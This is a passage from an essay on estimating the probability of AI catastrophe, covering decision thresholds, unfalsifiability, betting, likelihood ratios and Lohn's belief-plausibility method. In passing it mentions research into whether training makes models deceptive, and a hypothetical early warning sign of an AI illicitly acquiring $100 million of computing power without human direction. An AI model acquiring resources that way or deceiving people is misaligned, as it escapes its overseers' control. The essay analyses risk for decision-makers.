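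Very different estimates can still support the same decision, as with the locks on nuclear weapons. Suppose a precaution would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction and cost 0.01% as much as the loss from extinction. It is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.1%, so the tournament's superforecasters, at 0.38%, and its AI experts, at 3%, should both support it. If it costs ten times as much, the threshold rises to 1% and only the experts should support it. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about this kind of calculation because some people treat extinction as an almost infinite loss, so that even a minute probability would justify any sacrifice. That is a reason to distrust arguments from minute probabilities, but it doesn't apply to someone who sincerely thinks the risk is 10%, whose estimate has to be challenged directly.

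### Could a personal probability ever be wrong?

In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children in the city died before age six. Anyone with the same records could check his calculation. The Cosmos Institute contrasts this figure with a 30% probability that AI will wipe out humanity. If humanity survives, the forecaster can point to the other 70%, so it seems no outcome could prove the number wrong.

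The same is true of a 30% forecast of rain, as the essay recognises. It objects that people forecasting AI catastrophe, unlike rain forecasters, don't make hundreds of comparable predictions. It also uses Hájek's argument against the reply that personal probabilities need no reference class.

The charge of unfalsifiability is too broad, however, because one outcome can be strong evidence against an extreme forecast. The essay puts the estimate of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, at 95% or more. If that figure applied to this century and 2100 arrived without a catastrophe, that outcome would have been at least 18 times as probable under a 10% estimate as under his. It would hardly distinguish 10% from 1%, because it is only 1.1 times as probable under the lower estimate. The charge is therefore strongest against moderate estimates, which are the most common. In either case,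 the evidence would come too late to help anyone decide what to do now.

Defenders of subjective estimates point to finance. A particular company can't go bankrupt often enough to give a frequency, but investors don't dismiss the possibility as speculation. If lenders think a company has a 3% chance of failing within the year and repaying nothing, its promise to pay £100 in a year is worth about £97, ignoring interest. The 3% comes from people's judgement of the company's situation, and pension funds and governments take the resulting price seriously.

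This shows that institutions can use subjective probabilities of single events. But lenders lose money when they misjudge bankruptcies, and they make enough loans to discover their errors. The Cosmos Institute stresses that bookmakers and insurers also lose money when their estimates are bad, while nobody does for a bad estimate of AI catastrophe. An ordinary bet can't create that penalty, because a ticket that pays £1 if humanity dies out is worthless however likely extinction is, since nobody would be left to collect.

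Paying the pessimist first partly solves this problem. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction within ten years should be willing to take £100 now and repay up to £200 if the world is still there. For someone who thinks the chance is 1%, the figure is £101, and ordinary interest would be much larger than the £1 difference. Such bets can measure extreme pessimism, but they can't settle whether the risk is 1% or 0.01%.

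The essay proposes that researchers instead test narrower claims, such as whether a certain kind of training makes models deceptive. It notes that governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on the probability of one. They can fund several approaches, start with cheap and reversible measures, and expand a programme only when it reaches set milestones. This is sensible, although someone still has to decide how much to spend.

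### Do the two sides predict the same evidence?

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* calls a probability *canonical* if every reasonable scientific framework would give roughly the same number on the available evidence. The probability of a large asteroid strike is canonical because routine observations of orbits bear directly on it, but the essay argues that the probability of an AI catastrophe is not. Both optimists and pessimists can explain why there has been no catastrophe so far, so another year without one has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and barely changes either side's estimate.

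In the discussion that followed, one reader suggested that the inhabitants of a planet no meteor has ever hit could still work out that they were in trouble if they saw one the size of the Moon heading towards them. The essay's author agreed, because the event would be new but the physics wouldn't be, and said that with AI, people disagree about the mechanism itself. The reader replied that there is plenty of relevant evidence about algorithms, economics and politics, and that both sides of the debate appeal to it. The author answered that even a large amount of evidence doesn't help if both views predict all of it equally well.

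The argument depends mostly on that "if", which the essay assumes more than it shows. Its claim that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave the priors unchanged is false for many views. Anyone who expected a 10% risk in each decade would have given a thousand safe years a probability of about 1 in 38,000. Only a view that the danger starts at a level of ability AI still hadn't reached would survive those years.

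The two sides have also made different predictions that can now be checked. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave faster AI progress a higher probability than superforecasters did, and the faster progress happened. This supports the pessimists a little, since a catastrophe requires powerful AI. But it is almost no evidence about what powerful AI would do, and even the best short-range question from the 2023 project was expected to narrow the disagreement only slightly. The likelihood ratio isn't exactly 1, but it seems close to 1 on what powerful AI would do, which matters most.

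Likelihood ratios close to 1 change probabilities slowly. If each year's news were 1.1 times as probable on the pessimistic view as on the alternative, one person would move from 1% to about 2.6% over ten years, and another from 50% to 72%.

The essay's second difficulty is that people interpret the same news in opposite ways. Suppose a new model finds many previously unknown security holes. A pessimist concludes that AI's abilities are growing faster than our ability to control it. An optimist might see a warning that will push governments to regulate in time, and so lower their estimate of the risk. The essay infers that more evidence could widen the disagreement. But the optimist is predicting that regulation will follow. If a few such warnings pass without regulation, the optimist should raise their estimate of the risk.

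The definition of the event is also a problem. Some people define existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and the essay is right that no finite period of observation could confirm that a loss is permanent. But this difficulty doesn't affect a question such as whether fewer than 5,000 people will be alive in 2100.

As a remedy, the essay proposes that the two sides agree in advance on an early sign of danger and on which way each would move if it appeared. One suggested sign is an AI system acquiring $100 million worth of computing power illicitly and without human direction. This would work only if both sides expect such a sign to come before a catastrophe, early enough to react.

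### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, starts with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. How likely is a star on the next roll?

You know that one of the six faces has a star, so the chance of a star is at least 1/6. Lohn calls this the *belief* in a star. You also know that two faces are blank, so the chance is at most 4/6, which is the *plausibility* of a star. The gap of 3/6 reflects your ignorance about the three unseen faces. Someone who wants a single probability might say 1/3, since one of the three visible faces has a star. Someone else might assume that each hidden face is equally likely to have a star or be blank, which gives 5/12, or 42%. Nothing you have seen favours either answer.

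To apply this to AI, an expert would divide a total of 1 into certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and plausibility is 1 − N. Lohn calculates a probability as

p = C/(C + N)

Very different states of knowledge can then give the same number. Both rows of this table would appear in a survey as 25%, the median that the concerned group started with in the 2023 project:

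| C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

The first expert thinks they understand the situation and that it involves chance, while the second knows almost nothing. Keynes drew the same distinction with his two urns. Lohn adds that a group that puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and a group that puts it at 25% could even have the same belief in catastrophe and differ only over how strong the evidence against it is.

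But the formula implicitly assumes that whatever the second expert doesn't know would split in the same one-to-three ratio as the tiny amount they do know. If the ignorance is split evenly instead, the probability is 49.9%. Because the expert knows so little, the 25% comes mostly from the method.

Combining experts' estimates is harder still. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined belief is 32%, because both have evidence for catastrophe and neither has any against it. If the remainders represent certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the most common method, Dempster's rule, gives 4.2%, and another, Yager's rule, gives 3%. Bayes' theorem also gives 4.2% for two independent experts if they started from a prior of 50% and both lowered it. If they started from 1%, both have raised it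 a long way, and the theorem gives 81%. Lohn admits that having several rules with such varied results is an important shortcoming, and that experts have had less practice at estimating belief and plausibility than at estimating probabilities.

The main benefit for a decision-maker, which weight of evidence also offers, is a way to tell whether more research is worth paying for. Policymakers can get much of this benefit without arithmetic by following Lohn's advice to keep asking how probable a catastrophe is, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

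They lose a clear rule for acting, as the town with the uncertain flood risk did. If a precaution is worth taking when the chance of catastrophe exceeds 2%, the first expert's figures justify it, but the second expert's belief is far below 2% and their plausibility is far above it. Acting on plausibility alone would mean guarding against every disaster that nobody has studied, since anything is plausible when there is no evidence against it. A policy based only on belief would ignore any new danger until the evidence for it was strong, which for some dangers would be too late.
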